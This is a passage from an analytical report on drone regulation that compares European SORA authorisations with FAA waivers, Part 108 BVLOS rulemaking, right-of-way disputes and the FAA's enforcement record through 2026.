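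EASA promotes the certificate as "a quantum change in the efficiency" of drone services. Only organisations can apply, and the paperwork will be easier for firms that already employ safety staff than for a lone photographer. The arrangement also depends on good inspections, because the authority no longer sees each risk assessment before the flight.

### How well it has worked

The regulation tells authorities to issue authorisations "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The best-documented case was slow. In 2026 CATUAV, which operates as BCN Drone Center, obtained Spain's first SAIL III authorisation, for urban delivery flights beyond the pilot's sight. This took nearly a year of work with the Spanish authority and the drone's manufacturer, according to the company's announcement in sUAS News, *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization* (2026). That time includes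 the company's own preparation, and a first approval probably takes longer than later ones. But the authorisation came more than five years after the European rules took effect, and SAIL III is only halfway up the scale.

Much of the authorities' work goes into simpler flights. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA seeks industry feedback on simplifying authorisation rules for low risk operations* reports that, in approval data from member states, about 70 percent of authorised operations in the specific category are flights within the pilot's sight in towns, at SAIL I or II. EASA considers these flights low-risk and repetitive, but says they still go through "lengthy approval processes". The FAA had the same problem with waivers for night flights.

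Long-distance flights are less common. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category* reports an EASA survey of 11 countries, in which 496 of 2,486 active authorisations allowed flight beyond visual line of sight. The countries reported only 89 of the 496 as economically viable. Most of the 89 were in Germany and in Norway, which applies the EU's drone rules without being a member. EASA attributes this to "particular operational circumstances", so the concentration doesn't prove that the German and Norwegian authorities are better at approving flights.

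National authorities apply the common rules differently. Mobility Alliance's *White Paper BVLOS UAS Operations* (2025), from the drone industry, urges EASA to properly staff its task forces on uneven implementation and enforcement. EASA admits that countries do not yet agree on what counts as "atypical" airspace, where crewed aircraft are rare. That classification can change an operation's SAIL, and therefore the evidence the operator needs.

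### Changes in 2025 and 2026

EASA adopted SORA 2.5 in September 2025, after operators and authorities had found the earlier version ambiguous for nearly four years. For flights within the pilot's sight up to SAIL II, an authority may now grant permission without receiving the operations manual. EASA also eased the requirements for keeping drones within their planned area and removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements, which it considered disproportionate. The update was meant to make the rules more uniform, but each country could decide how long to keep accepting applications under the old version, so the changeover dates differed. EASA recommended six months, and Traficom, the Finnish authority, stopped accepting them on 31 March 2026.

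In 2026 EASA asked for comments on a larger change that would widen the open category and amend the standard scenarios. If the change covers the 70 percent, authorities would have more time for flights like the pipeline inspection. EASA also proposed a simpler form of U-space, the airspace where drones use digital traffic services. Countries could require fewer than the usual four services in places with little drone traffic, away from cities and controlled airspace. Several member states and at least one trade association raised concerns around a meeting on 15 July, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA/EC “U-space light” proposal hangs in the balance*.

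Identification rules are moving the other way. On 18 September 2026, EASA proposed requiring registration, online training and remote identification for drones above 100 grams, according to Fred's *Réglementation européenne* (2026), published on a French drone site. Authorities would also have to verify operators' identities, perhaps through an electronic identity card or a bank check. In June, DroneXL (2026) warned that a draft would extend registration, training and remote identification to nearly every camera drone in Europe. The registration requirement is not entirely new, because anyone flying a camera drone already has to register, whatever its weight, unless it is a toy. Remote identification would be the heavier burden for owners of small drones.

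### How far the comparison goes

Europe wrote its risk categories first and still faced a queue of applications. On both sides of the Atlantic, many operators applied individually for similar permissions just outside the limits of the general rule, and regulators then moved those limits or proposed to. This suggests that a regulator's workload depends more on where it sets the limits than on whether exemptions or categories come first, though two cases are too few to prove it.

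The dates also weaken the comparison. Part 107 had been in force for more than four years when the European rules took effect, so EASA could learn from the American experience as well as from its own members'. The figures are hard to compare too. About 20 percent of the authorisations in EASA's 2026 survey covered flights beyond the pilot's sight, compared with about 1 percent of American waivers in the first two years of Part 107. SORA may explain some of the difference, but the technology had eight more years to develop. Most of those American waivers were for night flight, which European pilots can do in the open category without permission.

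The FAA is a single agency, while a European operator deals with its national authority and, for a flight abroad, with the other country's too. If the pipeline crossed a border, the second authority would have to confirm that the precautions suited the local terrain, airspace and population before the drone could enter. Some European delays may therefore come from having many regulators, regardless of the order in which the rules were introduced.

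A fair comparison of the two systems' safety would need flight hours and accidents for similar operations in both places. Approval times and the number of permissions don't measure safety. When EASA adopted SORA 2.5, it planned to collect authorisation counts from national authorities and use and incident data from operators.

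## Long-distance flight and the unfinished rule, 2018 to 2026

Delivery companies and pipeline inspectors need to fly drones farther than the operator can see, which regulators call flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). In December 2026, more than ten years after Part 107 took effect, the FAA was still deciding requests for these flights case by case, and its general rule for them was awaiting White House approval.

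### What replaces the pilot's eyes

Pilots of crewed aircraft must watch for other traffic and steer clear of it, which is called "see and avoid". A Part 107 pilot does the same from the ground by watching the drone and the sky around it. Once the drone is out of sight, the operator needs equipment that detects other aircraft, and a person or software to move the drone out of their way. Engineers call this "detect and avoid".

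The easiest aircraft to detect are those that broadcast their position through a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). In GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report on how drones avoid other aircraft, one drone company describes picking up these signals from a few miles away. But the FAA requires ADS-B mainly at high altitude and around busy airports. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power it. Crop dusters and some helicopters work only in the low airspace where ADS-B is optional and drones also fly. Police and military aircraft may switch it off for sensitive missions.

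Drone operators can add sensors to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position, but these have weaknesses too. Cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds. Microphones can recognise the sound of different propellers but also pick up wind and motorway noise. Ground radar works at night, but it can have a short range and is hard to move.

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers, and most of the holders relied on receiving ADS-B signals. That same month, Transportation Department officials told GAO that ADS-B alone was not a reliable way for drones to avoid other aircraft. The waivers are consistent with that view because the FAA can limit each one to a particular place and add conditions. An operator inspecting power lines in a valley that crop dusters never visit may not need to detect aircraft that don't broadcast ADS-B. A general rule also has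 to work in valleys where crop dusters fly, which is the best technical reason for keeping BVLOS under individual approval for so long.

Groups representing private pilots want every drone flown beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) to have ADS-B reception, which picks up position broadcasts from other aircraft, plus a second sensor. A drone company objected that microphones and similar equipment add weight, which makes a drone more dangerous in a collision. That objection is fair for sensors on the drone. Sensors on the ground add no weight to it, but they tie the operator to one area.

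### Exemptions and air-carrier certificates

Part 107 waivers don't cover carrying other people's parcels beyond the pilot's sight for pay, or flying a drone of 55 pounds or more. Operators who do either fall under the general aircraft rules and need exemptions from those they can't follow.

Since 2018 the main legal basis for these exemptions has been Section 44807, which replaced Section 333. Under Section 333, the FAA released operators only from the airworthiness requirement. It has used Section 44807 to release them from the statutory requirement for a pilot certificate as well, according to its *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026). The exemptions have spread widely in farming, where they covered 38 drone models by April 2024, according to McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025).

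Delivery companies also need an air-carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines. The FAA had issued six to drone companies by the time of McNabb's article. Processing used to take two and a half years on average, and later six to eight months. Six companies are a small sample, and the first applicants probably had to wait while the FAA worked out how charter airline rules apply to an aircraft with nobody on board.

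### Pilot programmes

The FAA also gained experience by testing drone operations with state, local and tribal governments in its Integration Pilot Program from 2017 to 2020. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2022), the Transportation Department's auditor, concluded that it was uncertain when the FAA and industry would be ready for economically viable BVLOS flight across the country. The FAA had applied lessons from the pilot to its successor, BEYOND, but the problems that had limited the first programme remained.

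The FAA began BEYOND in October 2020 to move from waivers towards established rules. It had eight lead participants, including the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma. The FAA also ran two sets of partnership agreements, known as PSP and IPA, alongside BEYOND. Companies in these programmes used drones to carry medical supplies in Florida and inspect aircraft at Memphis airport.

By the end of its first phase, BEYOND had recorded 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The partnership agreements produced another 85,753 flights, 94 percent of them BVLOS.

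In North Texas, the FAA and NASA are working with drone companies to test a traffic management system. Each company shares its planned flights through approved software services so drones from different companies can avoid one another. In July 2024, the FAA let several operators fly commercial BVLOS drones in the same airspace there for the first time.

### The 2025 audit

The Inspector General reviewed these efforts in a report of 30 June 2025. Approvals for BVLOS operations had risen from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023.

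The FAA had issued only 190 BVLOS waivers, to 134 operators, by October 2024, so most of the 26,870 must have come through other routes or been something smaller than a waiver. If GAO's count of more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025 is comparable, the FAA issued over 800 in 14 months, after taking eight years to issue the first 190. Like the summary grants of 2015, this suggests that an agency can approve individual applications much faster without a new rule.

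The increase in approvals helped operators less than it appears. By the time of the audit, BEYOND had logged more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, but operators had flown fewer than 763 of them, about 2 percent, without a visual observer. The FAA's data showed no flights without an observer in the partnership programmes. A company that must post people along the route to watch the sky saves little by sending a drone, so flights with observers tested the aircraft more than whether the business was viable. They also provided little evidence about flights that rely on equipment alone to detect other aircraft, which a general rule would have to cover.

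The programme had six performance targets for BVLOS flight, and participants met only one. One target was eight BVLOS flights without an observer in a month, rising in later months. Three of the eight lead participants partly met it. Four said the targets didn't suit their projects, and all eight blamed technological problems and the lack of traffic management services. Two participants made 95 percent of the BVLOS flights, and the other six made about 2,200 in total.

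The data were also unreliable. FAA records showed that one operator had used visual observers on its BVLOS flights, but the operator told the auditors that it had not, so the true share of flights without observers may be higher than 2 percent. The FAA had also listed some operators under the wrong programme, and it didn't combine the data from its offices.

The auditors also found that the FAA was not using comprehensive data from the programmes to inform rulemaking. It had stopped collecting information on economic benefits and community reactions, which was one of BEYOND's goals, because the rule-writing team decided it no longer needed it. When the US Department of Transportation announced a second phase of BEYOND in August 2026, it said that the first had generated critical data that informed the coming rule. Both accounts can be partly true, since the FAA did draw on the North Texas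 trial when it wrote its proposal.

The FAA accepted all seven recommendations, including better targets, a single searchable store of flight data and a way to add participants, and planned to carry them out by 31 May 2026. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA will choose eight new state, local, tribal or territorial governments for the second phase and use revised performance measures. The participants will look at flights on airport grounds, in controlled airspace and across borders. The FAA announced the second phase about seven weeks after it sent the BVLOS rule to the White House, so the new data will come too late for the first version of the rule.

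### Permits and certificates under Part 108

The FAA published its proposed rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The US Department of Transportation describes the aim as a "predictable and clear pathway" for routine flights. An operator would still need the FAA's permission, but for a type of operation rather than a particular set of flights.

The proposal covers drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with cargo, 24 times the Part 107 limit, and flying at up to 87 knots (100 mph), according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). They would have to fly below 400 feet. The FAA would sort the ground beneath them into five categories by population density, from remote land (Category 1) to the centres of major cities (Category 5), with stricter requirements for denser areas. As in Europe's risk assessment, population density is a proxy for the number of people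 a falling drone might hit.

The proposal includes two kinds of authorisation. For parcel delivery, the dividing line would be as follows:

| | Operating permit | Operating certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with cargo | Up to 55 pounds | Above 55 pounds |
| Drones in use at once | Up to 100 | More than 100 |
| Population density | Categories 1 to 3 | Categories 4 and 5 |
| FAA review | Quick, for lower-risk work | Detailed review of the proposed operations |

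An operator that exceeded any one of the limits would need a certificate. Other activities have their own limits. Agricultural drones, for example, could weigh the full 1,320 pounds. The law firm Pillsbury puts the cap under a permit at 25 drones for agriculture, surveying and public-interest work, while DLA Piper puts the agricultural cap at 10. According to FAA material on the proposal, the agency could issue permits promptly. A certificate holder would also have to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards.

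Suppose the company with the 60-kilometre pipeline worked in Texas instead of Europe. Under Part 107, it would apply for a waiver, explain how it would avoid other aircraft, and wait for the FAA to judge its reasoning. Under Part 108, it could apply for a surveying permit, then inspect this pipeline and others like it within the permit's limits. If a route passed over a town that was too densely populated, the company would need a certificate or a detour, and it could know this before applying, unlike many applicants for Part 107 waivers.

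The manufacturer would test the drone against standards that industry bodies had agreed and set its operating limits, and the FAA would accept the aircraft on that basis, without requiring a standard airworthiness certificate. This extends the method the FAA already uses for flight over people, where it accepts a manufacturer's declaration. This approach is cheaper than traditional certification, but safety would depend heavily on how strict the industry standards are.

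### From the pilot to the company

Part 107 makes a certified pilot responsible for one drone at a time. That doesn't suit a company with 100 drones in the air, most of them flying themselves. Part 108 would instead make the organisation responsible and require it to appoint an operations supervisor, who answers for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights. Neither would need a pilot certificate, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* explains.

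The FAA would get more information in return. Operators would have to keep records of maintenance, mechanical failures and training, and track and record each drone's position and altitude throughout a flight. They would also have to report every loss of control, every case of unauthorised access and any damage above $500. Reports of lost control would let the FAA spot a faulty drone model before one injured somebody, if its staff analysed them, which they did not routinely do with the monthly reports from exemption holders.

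A second new rule, Part 146, would cover automated data service providers, the FAA's term for companies that run the traffic services that keep drones apart. These services would, for instance, check that each drone stays in the airspace its operator has planned to use. The FAA would approve the providers, and operators would buy the service from them. Until the rule exists, the agency approves providers through an interim process and issued its first acceptance in May 2024. Other operators who want to use an accepted service get a faster review.

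In the proposal, the FAA justified this arrangement by pointing to North Texas, where it had seen companies govern many parts of such a system themselves. One trial is weak evidence for a national system, especially since the companies had agreed to follow a common technical standard and the FAA and NASA were watching. A firm that enters a crowded market later, with no stake in the trial's success, may behave differently.

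AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* makes the industry's case for the proposal, describing the existing system as a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that limited growth. The trade association's members would benefit from the change, but the audit's figures support this claim. Even after 26,870 approvals in a year, very few BEYOND flights were of a kind that a business could repeat at a profit.

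The proposed rule would not suit every long-distance flight. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* notes that operators would have to register take-off and landing sites in advance and control access to them. This would be harder for a search team heading for an unfamiliar mountainside than for a parcel depot. The FAA would also forbid flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. In November 2026, industry officials described the rule as a starting point for commercial growth, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*.

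### Who gives way

The most contested part of the proposal concerns right of way. Drones under Part 107 must give way to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to the drone.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists the exceptions, in which aircraft that don't broadcast their position would keep priority over drones. They apply when the aircraft is arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, inside the busier kinds of controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas. A police helicopter with its ADS-B switched off would therefore have priority above central Houston, but not when following a river through farmland.

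The idea came from an advisory committee that reported to the FAA in March 2022. The FAA told GAO that the committee had not taken account of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or of police and defence aircraft flying with it turned off, and questioned whether these aircraft could give way. The exceptions in the FAA's version reduce this problem, but mostly in places where drones would face tighter limits anyway.

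The National Agricultural Aviation Association objected in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Its members fly crop dusters a few feet above fields while watching for wires and trees. Pilots can give way only to drones they have noticed, and small drones are hard to see from a cockpit.

Part 108 drones would have lights and Remote ID, but GAO describes a study in which some Remote ID transmitters that met FAA standards had only a fraction of the range of others. If a crop duster at 120 mph and a drone at the proposed top speed of 100 mph approach head-on, they close a one-mile gap in about 16 seconds, and a pilot without a receiver would have even less warning.

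The opposing argument is that if silent aircraft always had priority, their pilots would have less reason to buy a transmitter, and every drone operator would have to prepare for them. A drone can reliably detect a broadcasting aircraft with cheap equipment, but detecting a silent one takes heavier or less dependable sensors. The FAA therefore plans to set requirements for a cheap portable device that any pilot, even in a glider, could carry to keep the right of way. Most of the groups GAO interviewed supported such a device.

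Whether pilots will be able to buy one is less certain. The FAA had already written standards for the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, a simpler beacon for aircraft exempt from ADS-B. No manufacturer had produced one when GAO did its work, partly because of the cost. In 2024 tests of portable ADS-B devices, the FAA found that the signal weakened depending on where the device sat in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. Some private pilots also don't want to broadcast, because they fear officials will use the data to enforce noise rules.

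Priority for drones is much easier to defend if pilots can buy a working device before the rule takes effect. Otherwise, crop dusters and gliders would lose their current protection because a product didn't reach the market in time.

The FAA gave the public until 6 October 2025, 60 days in all, to comment on the whole proposal, and in September it refused requests for more time. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period for more input on right of way and the devices. In the reopening notice, part of its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the agency called the drones' priority a presumption with exceptions. The reopening suggests that the first round of comments had not settled the question.

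### Planning for the aircraft that cannot talk

A right-of-way rule would not let drones and crewed aircraft exchange information. The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting on ADS-B, so a drone can receive a helicopter's position but not send its own the same way. The FAA wants all aircraft to share their locations electronically and expects the first parts of such a system around 2035.

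In February 2026 GAO reported that the FAA's plans for drone detect-and-avoid work were incomplete. The agency's technical roadmap schedules the work from 2024 to 2030 but lists only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and milestones, and the Transportation Department agreed. Congress wants an integrated plan for the future airspace by May 2027.

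FAA officials told GAO that they had limited resources and had put them into the BVLOS rule and approving waivers. Case-by-case permission therefore makes applicants wait and also takes staff time away from the technology that would make many waivers unnecessary.

### The missed dates

The advisory committee began work in June 2021, and the FAA published its proposal more than four years later. In June 2025 Robbins, testifying to Congress for AUVSI, complained that the FAA had not produced a draft rule in the 39 months since the committee's report.

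In the FAA Reauthorization Act, signed on 16 May 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to publish a proposal. The president's executive order of June 2025, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance*, added earlier deadlines.

| Deadline | Set by | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2024 | Congress | Proposed rule | FAA published it 325 days late |
| 6 July 2025 | Executive order | Proposed rule | FAA published it 32 days late |
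| February 2026 | Executive order | Final rule | FAA missed the date |
| 7 December 2026 | Congress | Final rule | Still under White House review on 3 December |

The deadline for the final rule moved because Congress set it at 16 months after the FAA publishes the proposal. If the agency had met its deadline for the proposal, the final rule would have been due in January 2026. By publishing late, it gained almost 11 months.

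The FAA sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major rules for the White House, on 10 July 2026. Ryan reported on 3 December, four days before the deadline, that it was still there. Operators are still applying for waivers and exemptions.

Some of the delay had a good reason. The dispute over right of way is about collisions between drones and crewed aircraft, and settling it by ignoring the crop dusters would have been worse than the delay. Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that getting the safety design right will determine whether the US leads in autonomous aviation. But the dispute can't explain why the proposal took until August 2025, since the committee had raised the same issue with the FAA in March 2022.

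### A waiver without public comment

While the FAA prepared the general rule, it also began using a new way to grant individual permission. Section 927 of the 2024 act lets it waive aviation regulations for drone operators, even regulations that make no provision for waivers. The FAA explained on 1 April 2026 how it would use this power.

A Section 927 waiver and an exemption give similar relief, and the FAA applies the same safety standard and analysis to both. Applicants submit the same kind of evidence, such as an operations manual, a flight history and a safety case, and the FAA can impose the same conditions. But someone who petitions for an exemption must also show that it would benefit the public as a whole, and the FAA gives notice of the request and invites comments. A Section 927 waiver requires neither a showing of public benefit nor public notice and comment.

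The FAA will consider four grounds for using the new route, and a request may qualify on just one:

- The flights would have little effect on the public, as in a closed test area.
- They would be rare but valuable, as in disaster relief.
- They would involve new technology that needs repeated changes to its permission.
- The waiver would lead to a safer result, for example by leaving the operator more time to prepare.

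The agency's reasons are practical. It advises applicants to request an exemption at least 120 days ahead. A company testing a prototype might change the design several times before then, and some details may be trade secrets. Few members of the public would have anything useful to add about a drone flying over an empty test range, so dropping the comment period for such requests probably does no harm.

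The other grounds are harder to accept. To illustrate the fourth, the FAA describes an operator who is hired for a major concert or sporting event on a fixed date and needs time to rehearse. It adds that flight over people or the size of the aircraft may make extra preparation necessary. An operation could therefore qualify to skip public comment partly because it is risky. The shorter procedure leaves more time for training, but the people below and pilots sharing the airspace lose their chance to object.

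The FAA also has to decide, before hearing from outsiders, whether they would tell it anything useful. For example, the Astraeus exemption of 2014 would fit the third ground, because filming with drones was then a new use of new technology. Under the new procedure, the FAA might have approved the flights without hearing from the crop-dusting and hang-gliding pilots who asked for advance notice of them.

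Publishing the decisions would give the public back some of what it loses. The FAA already lists on its website the Part 107 waivers it grants, so other operators can see what it has accepted. In the Section 927 notice, it promised applicants a final decision but did not commit to publishing it.

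## The enforcement record, 2011 to 2026

Because the FAA inspected few drone operators, it usually learned of a violation only when somebody reported it. For more than ten years, it normally responded by explaining the rules to the operator, if it could find them. In January 2026 it told its investigators to send most drone violations to its lawyers instead.

### Education before punishment

The Pirker case, over a flight in 2011, ended in a payment of $1,100. While it was still under appeal, the agency gave its inspectors guidance on handling other unauthorized drone operators, reprinted in sUAS News' *Education, Compliance, and Enforcement of Unauthorized Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operators* (2014). Inspectors could consider enforcement if an operator was uncooperative or broke the rules on purpose, or if the flight posed a medium or high risk.

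A notice in August 2015 raised the threshold for formal discipline. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, inspectors were to try education first and suggest discipline only if the operator then wilfully broke the rules. The FAA cancelled the notice in March 2016 and sent inspectors back to the handbook chapter on crewed aircraft. But by then the agency also preferred education for crewed aircraft, under an agency-wide policy called the Compliance Program.

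The policy had a sensible basis. Many drone owners had never dealt with the FAA and did not know its rules, and a letter can correct that with less effort than a fine. A letter does less to deter someone who knows the rules and expects nobody to enforce them.

By April 2016 the FAA had opened 30 enforcement actions against drone operators and closed 18 of them. It had collected $22,805, an average of less than $1,300 per closed case. Over the same period it sent at least 625 education letters, about 21 for every enforcement action.

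Between November 2014 and January 2016 the agency also received 1,411 reports of drone events, mostly from pilots. The drone was at or above 400 feet in 71 percent of them and within 500 feet of another aircraft in 21 percent. In 4 percent a pilot took evasive action or declared a near miss. The FAA had not verified these reports, and a pilot who glimpses a small object at speed can easily misjudge its distance or mistake a bird for a drone. The total therefore cannot be treated as a count of violations the agency ignored, and in many cases it had no operator to pursue.

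### SkyPan

The largest of the 30 cases concerned SkyPan, a Chicago company that flew a camera on a model helicopter to show property developers the view from floors they had not yet built. In October 2015 the FAA proposed a penalty of $1.9 million, its highest until then for drone flights. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *FAA Proposes Record $1.9 Million Civil Penalty Against UAS Operator SkyPan International*, the FAA alleged 65 unauthorised flights between March 2012 and December 2014, 43 of them without clearance in New York's Class B airspace, the tightly controlled zone around the busiest airports. The Inspector General, who described the case without naming the company, reported 47 flights and a three-year investigation.

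The FAA also accused SkyPan of flying without an airworthiness certificate, a registration, a two-way radio or a transponder. For most of that period the company had no lawful way to do this work, because the FAA granted its first commercial exemptions only in September 2014. SkyPan said that "all but a few" of the flights came before then. That is a fair defence to the airworthiness charge but a weaker one to the airspace charge, since the company could have stayed out of New York.

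The FAA granted SkyPan an exemption on its standard terms in April 2015, six months before it proposed the fine. The agency thus accepted the company as a lawful operator while preparing to accuse it of careless or reckless flying.

The FAA and SkyPan settled in January 2017. SkyPan agreed to pay $200,000, plus $150,000 if it broke FAA regulations within a year and another $150,000 if it broke the three-year agreement, according to AIN's *FAA, SkyPan Settle Charges of Alleged Improper Drone Flights* (2017). It also agreed to help the FAA produce three public service announcements on the drone rules. The company neither admitted nor contested the allegations, and the FAA made no finding of violation.

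SkyPan's $200,000 penalty was nearly nine times what the FAA had collected from all drone operators by April 2016, but only about a ninth of what the agency had proposed. Pirker's penalty was reduced by about the same proportion. By the FAA's count of flights, SkyPan's penalty fell from about $29,000 per flight to about $3,100. As in Pirker's case, nobody ruled on whether the flying had been dangerous.

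### What inspectors could do with a report

GAO examined the next three years, October 2015 to October 2018, in an October 2019 report. Inspectors logged about 5,500 drone "occurrences" in that period and completed about 570 actions. About 470 were compliance actions, such as counselling or extra training. The other 98 were enforcement actions: 51 civil penalties, 44 administrative actions such as warning notices, and three suspensions or revocations of pilot certificates. The penalties ranged from $250 to $55,000. SkyPan's larger payment falls outside that range, presumably because GAO counted only investigations opened during the period.

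The occurrences included general inquiries, so they don't show that one violation in ten led to action. The differences between offices are more informative. Of the FAA's 78 district offices, 47 took five or fewer compliance actions in three years, while one took 59, more than double the next highest. Officials there said their managers had made drones a priority and built relationships with local police. Pilots in that district were probably not much worse than pilots elsewhere, so the number of actions depends heavily on how hard each office looked for violations.

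Inspectors needed the operator's identity to proceed, and they seldom got it from pilots or controllers. One office received sighting reports from air traffic controllers daily but did not open investigations because the reports rarely contained anything to act on. Inspectors at seven of the 11 offices GAO interviewed considered police the best source, but nine of the 11 law enforcement agencies said officers might not know how to respond or what to pass on. Inspectors could not search the drone register themselves and had to ask one of about 15 liaison agents.

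### Five years to stop one pilot

Michael DiCiurcio's case shows how much enforcement work one determined person can cause. He flew drones around central Philadelphia for his YouTube channel, at night and in fog, and nearly hit a church steeple. According to PhillyVoice, he had no remote pilot certificate, and prosecutors listed 26 unlawful flights in 2019 and 2020. The FAA warned him three times and offered him counselling.

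In February 2024 the Justice Department sued DiCiurcio. DroneDJ reported that the government wanted $1,501 for each violation, or $182,004 in all. That implies about 120 violations, or four or five per flight if the sum covered only the 26 listed flights. KYW Newsradio's *Feds fine high-flying South Philly YouTuber nearly $200K* reported that he was refusing to pay and was still flying.

He had no certificate for the FAA to suspend, and its fines had not stopped him. On 29 February 2024 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction. He breached it, the court held him in contempt, and in May he surrendered his drones. *Consent Judgment Entered Against Philadelphia Drone Flyer For Violations of FAA Regulations* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania) describes the judgment he accepted in January 2025, in which he admitted the allegations, gave up the drones, and agreed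 to take down the channel and never fly a drone in the US again.

The announced terms do not mention a payment. The government may have given up the money in return for the flying ban, which mattered more to public safety. Reaching this outcome took more than five years from the first listed flights and required work by the FAA, the Transportation Department's Inspector General, federal prosecutors and a court, an effort the FAA could not repeat for many people.

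### The fines of 2022 to 2026

In August 2024 the FAA (2024) announced that it had proposed $341,413 in penalties against 27 people between October 2022 and June 2024. The average was $12,645 per person, about 17 percent of the $75,000 maximum.

That comparison is only a rough guide. The maximum applies to each violation, and most of the flights the FAA described broke several rules, so the maximum for a single flight could be much higher than $75,000. But Congress raised the maximum to $75,000 only in May 2024, and the flights took place in 2021 and 2022, probably under a lower one. The FAA had also only proposed these penalties. If the 27 people negotiated the same discount as Pirker and SkyPan, they paid about $1,400 each on average, though most people do not fight a fine for years.

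The largest fine was $32,700. The operator had flown an unlit, improperly registered drone at night so close to a sheriff's helicopter in Florida that the helicopter's pilot abandoned the search for a burglary suspect to avoid a collision. The FAA took at least a year after the September 2021 flight to propose the fine.

In February 2026 the FAA (2026) announced another 18 fines, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770, for violations between 2023 and 2025. It did not give a total, but it itemised four fines that add up to $92,301. Given the stated range for the other 14, the average is between about $6,500 and $31,800. The largest fine was less than half the current maximum for one violation.

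That fine was for a flight near a wildfire in Maryland in April 2023. The drone came within about 140 feet of a police helicopter, and crews stopped aerial firefighting for 30 to 40 minutes, according to a DroneXL account of the cases.

The FAA also suspended or revoked the certificates of eight remote pilots in 2025. DroneXL reports a 300-day suspension for one pilot whose drone became entangled with a paraglider in California, forcing an emergency landing. Another pilot ran a drone light show in Orlando with the wrong flight files for some drones and boundaries that did not match the display. Drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old. DroneXL says the waiver system "worked as intended" in this case because the pilot had broken procedures promised in the waiver application. The waiver gave the FAA clear grounds for punishment but did not prevent the injury.

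Businesses can face much larger penalties. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed a $289,215 penalty against Gorge Drones of Washington state. It alleged that the company had spread fertiliser by drone on 15 occasions without an agricultural operator certificate, using an unregistered drone that had no airworthiness certificate. The proposed penalty is about $19,300 per occasion and equals 85 percent of the total the FAA had proposed against the 27 individuals. Gorge Drones may end up paying less, as SkyPan did when it settled.

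### Legal action becomes the default

President Trump's executive order of June 2025, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty*, called for full enforcement when drone operators endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions or fly in support of another crime. The FAA put this into effect on 21 January 2026 with Compliance and Enforcement Bulletin 2026-1.

The FAA's investigators already had to refer operators for legal action if they interfered with firefighting, police or emergency work. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026), a 2021 bulletin also called for revocation and a fine when certified drone pilots broke Part 107 in a way that showed a lack of care, judgment or responsibility. The new bulletin covers all drone operators and many more violations.

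*Hammer and Nails*, Zoldi's article for the trade site Autonomy Global, lists the violations that FAA inspectors must now refer to the agency's lawyers. Endangering the public includes unlawful flight over people or beyond the pilot's sight. Violating airspace restrictions includes entering controlled airspace without permission and flying without Remote ID. If a wedding photographer took off with a broken Remote ID module, an inspector could once have told her to replace it and closed the case. Now the inspector must refer her unless both the director of the inspector's programme office and the Chief Counsel approve an exception, which the director must justify.

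A certified drone pilot has more to lose than someone who never took the test. When certificate holders' flying shows a lack of care, judgment or responsibility, the FAA will generally seek both a fine and revocation, while an uncertified operator would normally face only the fine. Revocation generally extends to any other pilot certificates the holder has, so an airline captain could lose a career over a reckless drone flight.

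The FAA justified the stricter sanctions by citing a "proliferation" of violations that showed a lack of care or judgment. Crop-dusting pilots welcomed the change. The FAA may be right, but its staff also see more violations when there are more drones and when they look more closely.

Drone pilots objected most strongly to the combination of compulsory referral with a new security restriction, which DroneXL (2026) called "a trap, not a compliance framework". A nationwide notice had banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet above certain government facilities, vehicle convoys and their escorts. A pilot can look up an airport or a stadium before take-off but cannot know that an unmarked convoy is about to turn into the street.

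The objection is sound for moving restrictions, though DroneXL overstates the loss of discretion. FAA lawyers still decide whether a case has enough evidence and legal action is appropriate. The main loss is that inspectors can no longer settle a case with a conversation when they have met the pilot and believe the violation was an honest mistake.

The bulletin did not add any inspectors either. Jennifer Ambrose, a former FAA lawyer, told Zoldi that any increase in enforcement would largely depend on whether the agency had the resources to follow up.

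### DETER, the quick settlement

The FAA responded to the extra work with the Drone Expedited and Targeted Enforcement Response programme (DETER), which took effect on 17 April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). In an ordinary case, an investigator writes a report, managers review it, and lawyers check the evidence before proposing a penalty. The FAA called these steps "necessary to ensure fairness and legal sufficiency" but said they delayed enforcement.

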